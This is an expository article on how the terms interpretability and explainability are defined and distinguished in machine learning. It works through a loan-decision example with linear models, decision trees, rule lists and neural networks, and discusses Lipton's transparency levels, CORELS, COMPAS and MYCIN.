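# Interpretability and explainability in machine learning: how the two terms are defined and told apart

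## Models, black boxes and why the words need defining

Machine learning researchers use the terms interpretability and explainability when they ask how well people can understand a computer model. Interpretability is, roughly, the degree to which a person can understand how a model works from the model itself. Explainability is a system's ability, with or without added tools, to produce an understandable account of its workings or its outputs. The field that studies both is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

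These readings of the two words are common but far from universal. Some researchers treat the words as synonyms, some make one a part of the other, and some swap their meanings. The confusion matters in practice because lenders, courts and hospitals now use such models in decisions about particular people, and "the model is interpretable" can mean quite different things to those people.

### How a trained model turns inputs into an output

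A model takes facts about a case, called inputs or features, and returns an output. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment record and return "approve" or "refuse". It computes the output using its parameters, which are numbers or conditions that stay the same from one applicant to the next. In machine learning, a training procedure sets the parameters by adjusting them until the model's outputs fit a record of past cases well, such as thousands of old loans and whether each was repaid. A person can understand the training procedure without understanding the trained model it produces, or the other way round.

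Suppose Ana applies for a loan. She earns $40,000 a year and owes $18,000, so her debts come to 45 percent of her income. She has missed one payment in the past year and has held her job for three years.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. One such model might be:

score = 2 + 0.4 × (years in job) − 1 × (missed payments) − 6 × (debts as a share of income)

For Ana this gives 2 + 1.2 − 1 − 2.7 = −0.5, and if the bank approves only scores above zero, it turns her down. Logistic regression, a closely related method, also passes the score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, here about 38 percent. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO has trained its credit models using logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason for the choice.

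A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines which question comes next. For Ana, the answers might be no to "Two or more missed payments?" and then yes to "Debts above 40 percent of income?", which leads to an end point, or leaf, marked "refuse". An applicant with two or more missed payments would take the other branch at the first question and might never reach the second.

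A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements in which the first that applies decides. It ends with a default for everyone whom no rule has caught. A lender's list might run:

1. If the applicant has missed two or more payments in the past year, refuse.
2. Else if the applicant's debts exceed 40 percent of yearly income, refuse.
3. Else if the applicant has held the same job for at least a year, approve.

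Else refuse.

Ana has missed only one payment, so rule 1 does not apply. Her debts are 45 percent of her income, so rule 2 applies and the output is "refuse" before rule 3 is reached. If she had owed $16,000, exactly 40 percent of her income, rule 2 would not have applied and rule 3 would have approved her. The order of the rules also matters, because swapping rules 2 and 3 would get Ana the loan with the same debts.

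This list has three rules, not counting the closing "else". A person can write such a list by hand, or a training procedure can find one in data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a real example, which a program called CORELS produced from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. Rudin remarks that it looks like a rule of thumb that somebody made up without data.

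A neural network also multiplies and adds, but many times over. The inputs go to a first layer of units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of all the inputs, applies a simple non-linear step (replacing negative results with zero, for instance) and passes the result to the units of the next layer, until the last layer gives the output. Without the non-linear step, the whole network would reduce to a single linear model, but that step is also much of what makes the network hard to follow. A small network with three inputs, two layers of 100 units each and one output has 10,601 parameters, while the linear model above has four. Networks with many layers are called deep. They can have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), a survey published in a journal in 2020 that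 became a standard source for the field's vocabulary.

Anyone with the file can look up all of those numbers, but it is harder to tell what they mean. In the linear model, the weight on "missed payments" means that one more missed payment lowers the score by one, but a weight in the network's second layer multiplies an unnamed quantity that already mixes all the inputs. According to Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, which is too many for a person to follow from input to output.

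### Two ways to be a black box

People call a model a black box when they cannot understand how it works. According to Rudin, this can be because the model is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or because it is proprietary and its owner does not disclose it.

Secrecy or complexity alone can make a model a black box. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner treats the formula as a trade secret. Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret it if the owner published it. A large neural network would still be hard to follow even if its owner published every weight. People arguing about "opening the black box" can therefore misunderstand each other if one side means secrecy and the other means complexity.

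Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) lists three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine learning algorithms. On this view, a published linear model is still opaque to a borrower who doesn't know what a weighted sum is. Rudin's phrase "any human" excludes this case. Whether the definition should include it is disputed, because including it would make opacity depend partly on who is looking at the model.

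### Four loan models

Four imaginary loan models help to keep these matters apart.

- Model A is the three-rule list above, which the lender publishes.
- Model B is a rule list of the same form, also public, with 5,000 rules.
- Model C is a neural network with a feature-attribution tool attached.
- Model D is another three-rule list, which its owner keeps secret.

The tool in model C uses feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. Two widely used methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case, and Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. Suppose the network puts the chance of repayment at 70 percent on average across applicants, and at 35 percent for Ana. A tool that computes Shapley values divides the 35-point gap among her inputs, perhaps minus 28 for her debts, minus 12 for the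 missed payment and plus 5 for her three years in the job. It calculates these figures by feeding the network altered applications and recording how the output changes, so it doesn't need access to the weights. A linear model hardly needs such a tool. *Methods Overview* notes that the Shapley value of each input in a linear model is the input multiplied by its weight, minus the average of that product over the data.

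Model A is not a black box in either sense. Model D is a black box only because it is secret, and it would stop being one if its owner published three lines of text. Model C is a black box because it is complex, and it would remain one whatever the bank published. Model B is harder to classify. Each of its rules is as plain as those of model A, and a reader can inspect any of them, but nobody can keep 5,000 of them in mind. Whether it is "too complicated" depends on what the reader wants to find out.

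### The whole model or a single output

Ana wants to know why the bank refused her. A regulator might want to know whether the bank's model ever refuses people for their debts alone. Ana's question is local, meaning it concerns one output, while the regulator's is global, meaning it concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, count scope among the main differences between explanation methods.

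With model A, the same few lines answer both questions, but model B requires a separate answer to each. Suppose rule 3,112 is the first on the list that applies to Ana's application. A clerk can show her that rule, and she may well be satisfied with it. Strictly, the reason for the refusal also includes the fact that none of the 3,111 earlier rules applied, since any of them might have produced a different result, but the clerk can check that by machine. The regulator has a much harder job, because the effect of each rule depends on which applicants the earlier rules have already removed.

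The attribution scores of model C are local, meaning that they concern only Ana's application. Other tools are global and describe the same network as a whole. Permutation feature importance, for example, shuffles one input among all the applicants and measures how much the model's error grows. The result is an average over a data set, so an input that matters little on average may still have decided Ana's case. The owner of model D could give Ana a true local explanation and still keep the model secret, by telling her the one rule that decided her application and withholding the other two.

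### How the field got its name

Work on understandable models is older than either term. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace its roots to regression modelling, more than 200 years ago, and to rule-based machine learning from the 1960s. By the 1970s engineers were writing expert systems by hand. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and could print the steps behind a conclusion, but they were expensive to build and handled messy real cases badly. The methods that overtook them, including neural networks, construct their own internal representations from data. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the American defence research agency, describes the shift this way and attributes the problem of explainability partly to AI's success, because the newer models worked better but were harder to explain.

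*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits the first use of the abbreviation XAI to van Lent and colleagues in 2004. According to *XAI for Cybersecurity* (2022), they applied it to a system that explained the behaviour of computer-controlled characters in simulation games. DARPA's programme, which started in May 2017 and ran for four years, made the name popular. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to make systems understandable through effective explanations and because the team was interested in the human psychology of explanation. One of the programme's three research strategies was nevertheless called "interpretable models", so the programme treated interpretability as one route to explainability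 among others.

The number of publications then grew rapidly. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found two works from 2017, 22 from 2018, 934 from 2022 and 1,963 from 2024. "Interpretable machine learning" rose from four works in 2014 to 960 in 2024, while "interpretable artificial intelligence" reached only 64. This seems to be partly habit, as authors pair "explainable" with "artificial intelligence" and "interpretable" with "machine learning". In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) used a looser search of the Scopus database and found 8,097 publications from 2025 with both "machine learning" and "interpretable" in the title, abstract or keywords. All these counts reflect word choice at least as much as the amount of research. Rudin dates the field to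 the early 1990s or before and notes that many older papers on interpretable models use neither word in their titles.

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Three years later, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues still found no common understanding of "interpretability" or "explainability", despite many claims to have achieved them. More recently, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected 617 papers on the subject from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and had a language model answer 20 fixed questions about each. They found that 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method and 11 percent formally defined what the method was supposed to achieve. The 11 percent figure is rough, because the researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and disagreed with three,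 an error rate of 12 percent. A paper may also define its aim well in ordinary words. Even so, the errors would have to run heavily in one direction for most of the papers to contain a formal definition.

The four loan models show how widely a word can apply when it is left undefined. *Rule Lists*, a web page by the developers of CORELS, says the advantage of rule lists is that humans can interpret them, unlike black boxes such as neural networks. Its example has three rules and a default, and few people would object to the claim for a list that short. But the claim sets no limit on length and does not mention access, so it also covers model B, which has 5,000 rules that no loan officer will keep in mind, and model D, which no applicant has seen.

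## Interpretability as a property of the model

Whether model B, with its 5,000 rules, counts as interpretable depends on what a person should be able to do with a model. Lipton found that researchers had several abilities in mind, so "interpretability" had no single technical meaning.

Lipton groups these ideas under two questions. "How does the model work?" concerns transparency, meaning that a person understands the mechanism. "What else can the model tell me?" concerns post hoc interpretation, meaning information that people extract from a trained model by further means, such as the attribution scores for model C. Post hoc interpretation is possible without transparency. A human loan officer can give reasons for refusing Ana, but nobody can trace the refusal through the officer's brain, and the process that produced the decision may differ from the one that produced the reasons. Lipton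 admits that the distinction is not sharp, since people use some post hoc tools to find out what a model's parameters do, which is part of how it works.

Transparency has three forms, depending on whether a person understands the whole model (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) or its training procedure (algorithmic transparency).

### Simulatability

A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. Model A easily meets this definition because a person has to check at most three rules. The linear model from the loan example requires three multiplications and a few additions. The small network with 10,601 parameters requires 10,400 multiplications, which would take a person 29 hours at ten seconds each.

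Lipton notes that the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction can grow at very different rates, so simulatability may come in two kinds. For example, in a full binary decision tree of depth 20, every path from top to bottom has 20 yes-or-no questions. Each level doubles the number of paths, so the tree has 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves and 1,048,575 questions. A clerk who needs five seconds per question can find one applicant's result in 100 seconds, but reading every question once would take about 61 days nonstop. One more level would double the size of the tree but add only five seconds per applicant. The tree is therefore simulatable if the test is to work out one prediction, but not if the test is to take in the whole model.

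A rule list has no such gap. If rule 3,112 of model B is the first that applies to Ana, the clerk has to check 3,112 rules, which takes more than four hours at the same speed. The work also grows with the model in linear models and ordinary neural networks, because each prediction uses every weight.

Lipton argues that human attention is so limited that people's judgements of what counts as "reasonable" time can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Lipton therefore concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. Each family includes models of every size, and a compact neural network can be more transparent than a very long rule list.

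A small example bears this out. Take a network with Ana's three inputs, one layer of two units (u and v) and one output:

u = 6 × (debts as a share of income) + (missed payments) − 0.2 × (years in job) − 2

v = 0.5 × (years in job) − (missed payments) − (debts as a share of income) + 0.2

score = 0.5 + 2v − u

The network replaces u or v with zero if it is negative. For Ana, u is 1.1 and v is 0.25, so the score is −0.1 and the bank refuses her. The network has 11 parameters, and anyone can check its result by hand in a couple of minutes, while checking Model B's could take all day.

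A person can follow a model's calculation and still not know which steps mattered. The decision tree from the loan example checks Ana's missed payments and then her debts before reaching "refuse". If two or more missed payments lead straight to "refuse", then anyone with debts above 40 percent is refused whatever their payment record, so the missed-payments test on Ana's path was not needed for her refusal.

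Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that this surplus can be arbitrarily large, even in the smallest tree that computes a given function. They also found surplus tests in trees from textbooks and in trees that a program had optimised to be sparse. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) states that a path can test every input even when a single input settles the result. Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their conclusion depends on that definition, since Ana's path is easy to follow with or without the extra test. Their algorithms remove such tests in negligible time, so the finding is more an argument against reading a path as a list of reasons than against using trees.

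### Decomposability

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton gives the example of a tree node that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Model B fails on simulatability but does well on decomposability, because each of its rules makes sense on its own. The 11-parameter network does worse because its unit u mixes debts, missed payments and years in the job, and it is hard to say what the mixture stands for.

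Decomposability also requires understandable inputs. A rule such as "if x17 exceeds 0.4, refuse" is easy to apply, but it is not decomposable if nobody can say what x17 measures. This requirement excludes models with anonymous inputs and some models whose inputs engineers built by combining and transforming the original data.

Lipton warns that the weights of linear models are fragile, even though these models seem easy to interpret because each weight appears to give the strength of the link between an input and the outcome. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

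A made-up example shows how the sign can change. Suppose there are 1,000 older people, 800 of them vaccinated, and 1,000 younger people, 200 of them vaccinated. Flu puts 8 percent of the vaccinated older people in hospital and 10 percent of the unvaccinated ones. For the younger people, the figures are 1 and 2 percent. The vaccinated do better in both age groups. But overall, 66 of the 1,000 vaccinated people go to hospital and only 36 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are older. A model without age as an input would give vaccination a positive weight, as if it raised the risk, and adding age would turn the weight negative.

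The same thing happens in real data. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, reviewed 23 observational studies of flu vaccination. In British general-practice records of people aged 65 and over, the odds of a hospital stay for respiratory illness were 1.18 times as high for the vaccinated as for the unvaccinated. After adjustment for age, medical risk and repeat prescriptions, the ratio was 0.79. A weight in a logistic regression is the natural logarithm of such a ratio, so the weight on vaccination would change from about +0.17 to −0.24. The review gives no margin of error for the unadjusted figure, so chance may explain part of the change. In most of the other studies, adjustment changed the size of the estimate but not its direction.

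Adding inputs does not necessarily bring the weight closer to the vaccine's true effect. In Canadian data in the same review, adding people's illnesses to the model made the vaccine look more effective, and then adding how well they coped with daily life made it look less effective. Remschmidt and colleagues thought it was impossible to tell whether the adjusted estimates were too high or too low.

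An input can have a large weight even if it has no link to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may still need age to correct the reading. Suppose a patient's reading is 150 and the normal level for their age is 135. The model uses the difference, 15. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) sets out the general case, in which the weights are 1 and −1. Someone who took the size of a weight as a measure of importance would think the two inputs were equally informative about the disease, although one only removes noise from the other.

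The arithmetic of a linear model is still clear. But people often want to use a weight to learn something about borrowers or patients, and for that they need to know which other inputs are in the model. Decomposability means that each part of a model can be understood, but a linear weight can be only partly understood on its own.

### Algorithmic transparency

Lipton uses the term algorithmic transparency for the training procedure. When a program fits a linear model by least squares, the error forms a bowl over the possible weights. If no input is a linear combination of the others, the bowl has a single lowest point, and mathematicians can prove that training will reach it, even when the training data hasn't been seen yet. This is useful to a bank that retrains its model every night with no one overseeing it. Deep learning's training methods work well in practice, but Lipton wrote that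 researchers did not understand how they work and could not guarantee in advance that they would succeed on a new problem.

Lipton pointed out in an earlier article, *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015), that someone who understands only the training procedure might still be able to say for certain that the model is the best of its class. He suspected that people outside machine learning seldom want this when they ask for interpretability, and Ana would probably agree.

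Algorithmic transparency can also conflict with decomposability. Lipton observes that deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which people can recognise. A linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a training procedure with guarantees and inputs with obvious meanings.

### Do the levels nest?

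Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopt Lipton's three terms but nest them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. A person can simulate a small decision tree, and can still understand the parts of one that is too large to simulate. If the tree grows further and its inputs are complicated, only algorithmic transparency remains. Multi-layer neural networks have none of the three properties.

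They also redefine algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input to its output. Their example is still the error surface of a linear model, which belongs to training, so their account partly covers training as well. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, follow the new sense more consistently. Their example is k-nearest neighbours, which finds the past cases most similar to a new one and copies their outcome. It has almost no training procedure, since it just stores the past cases, but how it reaches an output is clear.

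Lipton's original definitions are not nested. The table applies them to several models. CORELS, the program that produced the Broward County rules, counts as a well-understood training procedure because it searches until it can prove that no other list built from the same conditions scores better on its measure of accuracy and length.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
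|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's three rules, found by CORELS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same three rules, found by a poorly understood search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three rules over anonymous inputs, found by CORELS | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model B's 5,000 rules | No | Yes | Depends on the training |
| Linear model with 10,000 anonymous inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Network with 11 parameters | Yes | Doubtful | No |
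| Model C's large network | No | No | No |

The levels are not nested, because a "yes" in the first column does not require a "yes" in the other two. With the list over anonymous inputs, a clerk can apply three rules about x17 without knowing what x17 is. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar case in which its author trained a decision tree of depth 3 on the 784 pixel values of digit images. A person needs only three comparisons to reach an answer, but the author could not see why the tree split on those particular pixels.

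Barredo Arrieta and colleagues can answer this, because they require a simulatable model to have readable inputs and to be something a person can reason about as a whole, so a list about x17 would not qualify. The step from simulatability to decomposability then holds, but only because their definition of simulatability includes decomposability. Their definition also leaves no term for what the clerk can do with the anonymous list.

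The two versions of model A have identical rules and differ only in how they were produced, one of them by a poorly understood search. If algorithmic transparency is about training, only the other version has it, and inspecting the rules will not show which version that is. If it is about the path from input to output, both versions have it, and the nesting holds at this point. The nested scheme therefore measures how much of a finished model a person can follow, but it does not cover Lipton's question about training.

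Even as a scale, the classification by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues works better for some model families than for others. They accept that a single perceptron, a network of one unit, is simulatable, but they don't count any network with more than one layer as simulatable, including the one with 11 parameters that anyone can work through by hand. They judge simulatability by model family, whereas Lipton would judge it by model size.

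### The levels in current research

Researchers still sort models by kind of transparency. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods on 216 data sets and labelled each with its main kind: simulatability for decision trees, decomposability for linear models, and algorithmic transparency for k-nearest neighbours. They credit the framework to Lipton but define algorithmic transparency as an open process from input to output.

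Billa and colleagues limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six, so no tree has more than 63 questions. The label "simulatable" is reasonable for trees of that size. The label for linear models is less informative, because a model with three inputs gets the same one as a model with thousands, though only the small one is easy to work through by hand. They did not try to measure interpretability itself, arguing that no objective measure is generally accepted.

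*Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) uses Lipton's levels as design requirements. A biologist should be able to work through a prediction step by step in reasonable time, and each part of the model should have a clear meaning and a contribution that the biologist can inspect in isolation. The paper leaves out algorithmic transparency, perhaps because a theorem about training would do little to help a biologist check a prediction against known biology.

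Other papers define simulatability and decomposability differently. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations of it. Model C might be highly simulatable in this sense if its attribution scores were good enough, even though nobody could work through its calculations. Palar and colleagues call a model decomposable if its output is a sum or other combination of contributions from single inputs or their interactions, and they point out that such contributions can be hard to interpret. The linear model with 10,000 anonymous inputs is decomposable by their definition, since its score is a sum of 10,000 separate terms, but not by Lipton's, because nobody can say what any of the inputs mean.

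## If-then rules as the ideal of an understandable model

Although a person can work through the 11-parameter network by hand about as easily as a short rule list, researchers tend to choose rules as their example of an understandable model. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call this the conventional wisdom of machine learning and give several reasons for it. An expert who knows nothing about machine learning can read a rule directly. People can also read rules one at a time, and a single rule is often easier to understand than the whole model. Rules also provide both global and local explanations, because the full set describes the model and the rule that applies to a case explains that case.

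The second reason holds better for some rule models than for others. In model A, the published three-rule list, rule 3 mentions only the applicant's job. But it applies only when the two rules above it don't, so it approves people who have held a job for a year, have missed fewer than two payments and owe no more than 40 percent of their income. In an unordered rule set, each rule has to state all of its conditions, which makes the rules longer but lets a reader understand each one without the others. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite an argument that rule sets are more interpretable than ordered lists for this reason.

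### From expert systems to learned rules

Much of the reputation of rules as understandable comes from expert systems, especially MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. One of its builders added a debugging command that displayed the rule the program was currently trying to apply, written in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that displaying the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor.

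*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a session with a later version of MYCIN. The program asks whether the patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences). When the doctor types WHY, it replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, and prints the rule that connects the two. A second WHY leads to whether the patient has received steroids, and a third to which organisms are causing the infection, since a patient with bacterial meningitis who takes steroids may be infected with *E. coli*, among others. The program answers each WHY by looking up which rule contains the current question and what that rule would conclude.

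The same rules therefore served as both the reasoning and the explanation. A system could explain its behaviour by displaying the sequence of rules behind it, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie described as somewhat trivial but quite effective. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and laypeople are more likely to accept a program's advice if it can explain its actions.

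People wrote MYCIN's rules by hand. For programs that learn from examples, Ryszard Michalski proposed a "comprehensibility postulate" in 1983, which he considered crucial. As Fürnkranz and colleagues quote it, the postulate requires that "descriptions generated by inductive inference bear similarity to human knowledge representations". This means a learning program should state its results in roughly the form that an expert in the field might use to describe the same data. This standard is different from both accuracy and brevity, although Fürnkranz and colleagues complain that later researchers mostly reduced it to brevity.

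Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) reported in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* that their program had learned decision rules in three medical fields that were as accurate as human experts. So rules could resemble experts' own descriptions and still match the experts' accuracy.

In 1988 Michie graded learning programs by three criteria, each of which includes the one before:

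- Weak: the program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong: the program also states what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules.
- Ultra-strong: the program also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the training data alone.

An ordinary neural network meets only the weak criterion. A program that learned model A would meet the strong one, but so would a program that learned the 5,000 rules of model B, because the criterion sets no limit on length. A rule about an anonymous input x17 would also qualify, because it is symbolic. The ultra-strong criterion is much more demanding, since checking it requires an experiment with people and not just a look at the rules. Researchers did not document such an experiment until about thirty years later.

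### How CORELS chooses a rule list

A modern rule learner has to decide how much accuracy a shorter list is worth. Rudin wants models that look as if somebody had made them by hand but that are as accurate as other machine learning models, which is close to what Michalski asked for. CORELS, the program behind the Broward County rules, looks for the list with the lowest value of

score = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

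The number λ (lambda) is a penalty the user sets in advance. When λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Suppose the program is comparing three lists. The first has no rules, only a default, and misclassifies 45 percent of the training cases. The second has three rules and an error of 34 percent, and the third has ten rules and an error of 32 percent. With λ at 0.01, the three-rule list scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the ten-rule list scores 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42. The shorter list wins, because the seven extra rules cost 0.07 and save only 0.02. Other values of λ give other winners:

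| λ | No rules, 45% error | Three rules, 34% error | Ten rules, 32% error | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.450 | 0.346 | 0.340 | Ten rules |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.42 | Three rules |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.82 | No rules |

CORELS can prove that its list has the lowest score, but only for the chosen value of λ, the penalty added for each rule. The penalty is the same for a rule with one condition as for a rule with four, and the score does not measure whether a reader finds three rules easier than ten.

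Finding the best list is hard because there are so many. With 100 possible conditions and two possible outputs, there are about 10^23 lists of ten rules. Older methods added conditions one at a time and then removed the ones that seemed unhelpful, without attempting a full search. According to Rudin, they might end up with 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate.

CORELS avoids trying every list by proving that most of them cannot score better than one it has already found. Two of these shortcuts follow directly from the formula. Once the program has found a list that scores 0.37, it can ignore all lists with 37 or more rules, since their penalty alone is at least 0.37. It can also reject a list based on its first few rules. If the first two rules misclassify 36 percent of all the training cases, every list that starts with them scores at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, because later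 rules don't apply to those cases. Using such theorems and fast code, CORELS found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

### The recidivism rules and COMPAS

The Broward County list can give odd results. For a woman with three prior offences, it predicts an arrest if she is aged 21 to 23, but not if she is younger or older. The first rule covers only men aged 18 to 20, so it does not apply to her. The second predicts an arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. The third requires more than three offences, so at any other age no rule applies to her and the list predicts no arrest.

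An oddity in a rule list may reflect a real pattern in the data, or it may be a side effect of keeping the list short. Reading the list isn't enough to tell which. But anyone who reads it can find the oddity in a few minutes and ask about it, which would be much harder with a large network.

Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary risk score that uses more than 130 factors. On the Broward County data, the two have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. The list needs only a person's age, sex and number of prior offences, and it is free, while courts need an expensive licence for COMPAS.

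The comparison is good evidence that the extra factors and the secrecy brought little or no accuracy in that county, but weaker evidence about other places. CORELS learned its rules from the county's records, whereas experts designed COMPAS from surveys and their own knowledge, so the list might do less well elsewhere. Even with similar error rates, the two tools may make their errors about different people, so a defendant might be rated a high risk by one and a low risk by the other.

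Using fewer inputs also reduces the chance of data-entry errors. Rudin notes that typing errors are common in COMPAS forms and sometimes affect bail decisions. If clerks enter 1 percent of items incorrectly and the errors are independent, a 130-item form has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3 percent for a three-item form.

### When rules get long

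The recidivism list is easy to read partly because it is short. Rudin cites the psychological estimate that people can handle at most seven items at once, give or take two, and model B has 5,000 rules. CORELS would almost never produce a list that long. When there are two outcomes, a default prediction alone is right for at least half of the training cases, so its score is at most 0.5. The penalty for 5,000 rules stays within 0.5 only if λ is 0.0001 or less. With λ at 0.01, the limit is 50 rules, still far more than seven.

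A single rule can also be too long, even if experts wrote it. One of MYCIN's rules divided the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid into five ranges and gave each range a set of weights for and against viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. Clancey found the rule formidable until he drew it as a graph. An expert then summarized it by saying that a level below 40 suggests a viral infection and a level above 100 suggests one of the others. This version is less exact and could not replace the rule in the program, but it is probably closer to what Michalski meant by a description that resembles human knowledge.

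The shortest rules are not necessarily the best. A model that always predicts the more common outcome is as short as a model can be, and in the example above CORELS returns it when λ is 0.05. Fürnkranz and colleagues call such a model very interpretable but in most cases not very plausible, meaning that users are unlikely to accept it as an explanation. In their study, people showed no general preference for shorter rules.

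Rudin makes a different exception to the demand for brevity, noting that a logical model can be large and still give a short explanation for each case. Such an explanation would be enough for Ana but not for a regulator.

### How a decision was reached and why it is right

A short rule can be clear and still puzzle its reader. One of MYCIN's rules reads, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls joining the project in 1975 and knowing what all the words in this rule meant, but not understanding why it was correct.

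The rule leaves out the cause, which is that the antibiotic tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently blackens a child's teeth. MYCIN had no record of this, so it could report that it had applied the rule but could not justify it. Clancey discovered how serious this gap was when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules, because the students needed reasons that the rules did not contain.

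The experts couldn't always supply the missing reasons either. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not recalling steps they normally took. A justification also has no natural end. Justifying the tetracycline rule leads to the chemistry of bone and then to the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug can blacken teeth, because they already know why that is undesirable. How much explanation a rule needs therefore depends on what its reader knows.

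The form of the rules also hid the reasons behind the order of MYCIN's questions. The program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so the numbering often determined which question came first. Within a rule, the order of conditions could matter for reasons unrelated to medical evidence. One rule tested whether the patient was over 17 before testing whether the patient was an alcoholic, so that the program wouldn't ask about alcoholism in children. The rule was in plain English, but a reader could still mistake the age condition for evidence for the diagnosis.

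Whether this is a failure of interpretability depends on how the term is defined. Rudin separates understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. A rule list can fully provide the first without the second. Fürnkranz and colleagues include both under interpretability but give them different names. Their example is a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered ones. Its "syntactic" interpretability is high because anyone can apply it, but its "epistemic" interpretability is low because it doesn't fit anything people know about weather. They use "justifiability" and "explainability" as synonyms for epistemic interpretability. In this usage, a model is explainable if it agrees with existing knowledge, whether or not it comes with an explanation of its predictions.

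The gap is wider for learned rules than for MYCIN's. The tetracycline rule was based on a medical fact, even if the program did not contain it, whereas the recidivism rules are based only on patterns in one county's records. Perhaps nobody knows why a woman's prediction should change at 21 and again at 24.

A rule can still be useful without its justification. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, discuss a bank customer who asks why her loan was refused and is told that the algorithm's output was "no". They accept that this may be a reason, but not that it explains the refusal. For them, an explanation has to be relevant to the purpose of the question, be at least approximately true, and help the hearer act in a more informed way. Model A's second rule does well by these criteria. Ana can see from it that her debts exceed 40 percent of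 her income, so she knows that paying off $2,000 would get her the loan, even if she never finds out why the lender chose 40 percent.

Clancey later doubted that understanding lies in the rules at all. He had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but decided that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. He also adopted the view that whether a design is a "glass box" depends on how it relates to a community's practices, not on the system alone. If so, the same rules may be clear to hospital staff who know how tetracycline affects teeth but puzzling to the computer scientist who entered them.

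### Conditions that do no work

Unlike MYCIN's age condition, which had a non-medical purpose, the missed-payments test on Ana's path through the decision tree had no purpose, because her debts alone were enough for a refusal.

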